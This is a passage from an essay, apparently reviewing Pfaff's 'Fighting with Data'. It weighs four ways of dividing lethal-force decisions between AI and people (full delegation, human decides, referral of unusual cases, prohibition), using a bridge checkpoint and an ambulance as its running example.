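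He proposes asking how well the whole system fits its surroundings in three respects. Representational fit is whether the system picks up the relevant information and presents it clearly. Inferential fit is whether people and machines together produce plausible explanations suited to the situation. Adaptive fit is whether feedback leads them to revise their conclusions. At the bridge, one could ask whether the system has any way to record the ambulance, whether it allows for innocent reasons for driving without lights, and whether a report from the soldiers on Monday changes what it does on Tuesday.

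*Fighting with Data* opens with an example in which a program detects armored vehicles spread too widely for defense and too irregularly for an attack. Soldiers suggest that the vehicles may be a feint, or may be protecting something valuable such as air defenses. They have the program look for radio signals and supply trucks that would support either idea, and it also searches past reports for similar cases. Here people supply the explanations and the program helps test them, though a current language model could suggest explanations too.

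Pfaff also cites a report on the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where AI allowed 20 people to do fire support work that took significantly more people during the Iraq War. He sees this as redistributing thinking across the whole process, not just speeding it up. The change could also remove knowledge if the people who used to pass reports along added remarks like "that's the ambulance again". The new system may lack those remarks, and nobody may have noticed that they were part of the job.

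His approach usefully directs attention to these connections, but the line between puzzles and mysteries is less clear than he suggests. Looking at the video again will confirm that the vehicle is a van and has no lights, so the program will pass the test for a puzzle. But the officer needs to know who is driving the van and why, which the video doesn't show.

Measuring fit also takes repeated attempts. Pfaff notes that "predators do not have to catch all the prey they chase". A lion that misses an antelope has harmed no one and can try again, but if the system fires at the ambulance, its later improvement will not help the patient. Systems that use force therefore need to get much of their feedback from exercises, and from trials in which they only recommend actions, before they are allowed to fire.

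### Four ways to divide the work

A military that wants to use AI in decisions about force can choose among four basic arrangements, which differ in the kinds of missing knowledge they can supply.

| Arrangement | Missing knowledge it can supply | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full delegation in a bounded task | Some of what people could say but haven't, because they have to set limits beforehand | Very fast, but nobody catches what the limits leave out |
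| Machine advises, human decides | All four kinds, if the person has the knowledge and the time to use it | Slower, and over-reliance can make the check worthless |
| Machine refers unusual cases | Mainly facts that are unstated or out of its reach, if it asks someone who knows them | Delays some decisions, and misses confident mistakes |
| Prohibition | None by itself, since the person who decides may lack the same fact | Slowest, and dangerous against very fast attacks |

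Full delegation is easiest to defend where there is little local knowledge to miss. A warship far from shipping lanes and friendly aircraft can let a machine fire at incoming missiles, because almost anything flying at it that fast is a threat and a person may be too slow. Setting the limits also makes officers state things they would otherwise assume, such as that no friendly aircraft will be in the area. Someone then has to make sure those statements stay true. The Patriot batteries in Iraq fired automatically in a sky full of friendly aircraft, which the limits in their software did not reflect.

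**Leaving the decision to a person** offers the most in principle. She can use skills she can't describe, remember what nobody recorded, and notice that the machine has failed to follow part of its instructions. According to MeriTalk, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff would require a human commander to keep final authority whenever an AI weapon uses force. But as the calculation above suggests, this arrangement is worth little if the commander is far away and inclined to agree with the machine. Having her record her own view before she sees the machine's recommendation would make it harder for her to drift into agreement, although it would take longer.

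**Referring unusual cases** to people saves time because they review only a few cases. Directive 3000.09 already requires a version of this. But a machine that lacks a crucial fact may still be confident, like the hotel's pricing program, and so fail to refer the case. Officers can reduce this risk by also setting triggers that do not depend on confidence, such as any vehicle within a kilometer of a clinic, and by having people review a few cases chosen at random.

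The query also has to go to the right person. Militaries tend to refer problems to someone with more authority, but the people who know about the ambulance are privates and sergeants. The machine should therefore often send two messages, one to them for the facts and one to their superiors for permission. An enemy can jam both or use decoys to flood people with questions. If no answer comes, the safe default at the bridge is to hold fire, while on a ship under missile attack it may be to shoot.

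**Prohibition** of lethal autonomous weapons would keep machines from deciding to attack without knowledge that a person might have. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations have called for a ban before these weapons come into wide use. Their reasons include the risk of mistakes, accountability, and the laws of war. The US government opposes a ban and argues that automated targeting could hit military objectives more accurately, with less harm to civilians. This may be true for some weapons, in which case banning them would lead to more deaths. People can also make terrible mistakes when their instruments are right, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

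The case for prohibition is strongest where a mistake would be enormous and irreversible. A bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to authorize nuclear launches. The few extra minutes a human takes to decide can be valuable there because more information may arrive, as Petrov's radar reports would have. Under a ban, the military would still have to get the relevant facts to the person deciding.

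A commander can combine these arrangements in one order. At the bridge, the captain might let the machine shoot down attack drones on its own, after confirming that his own side will fly none there that night. For vehicles, it could alert the soldiers at the barrier and prompt them for what they know, but never fire. If the van turns out to be the ambulance, a soldier can record that in the machine so the next night's crew won't have to ask. Permission to shoot should end at dawn or when the last of the brigade is across, whichever comes first, because there will then be no reason to take the risk.
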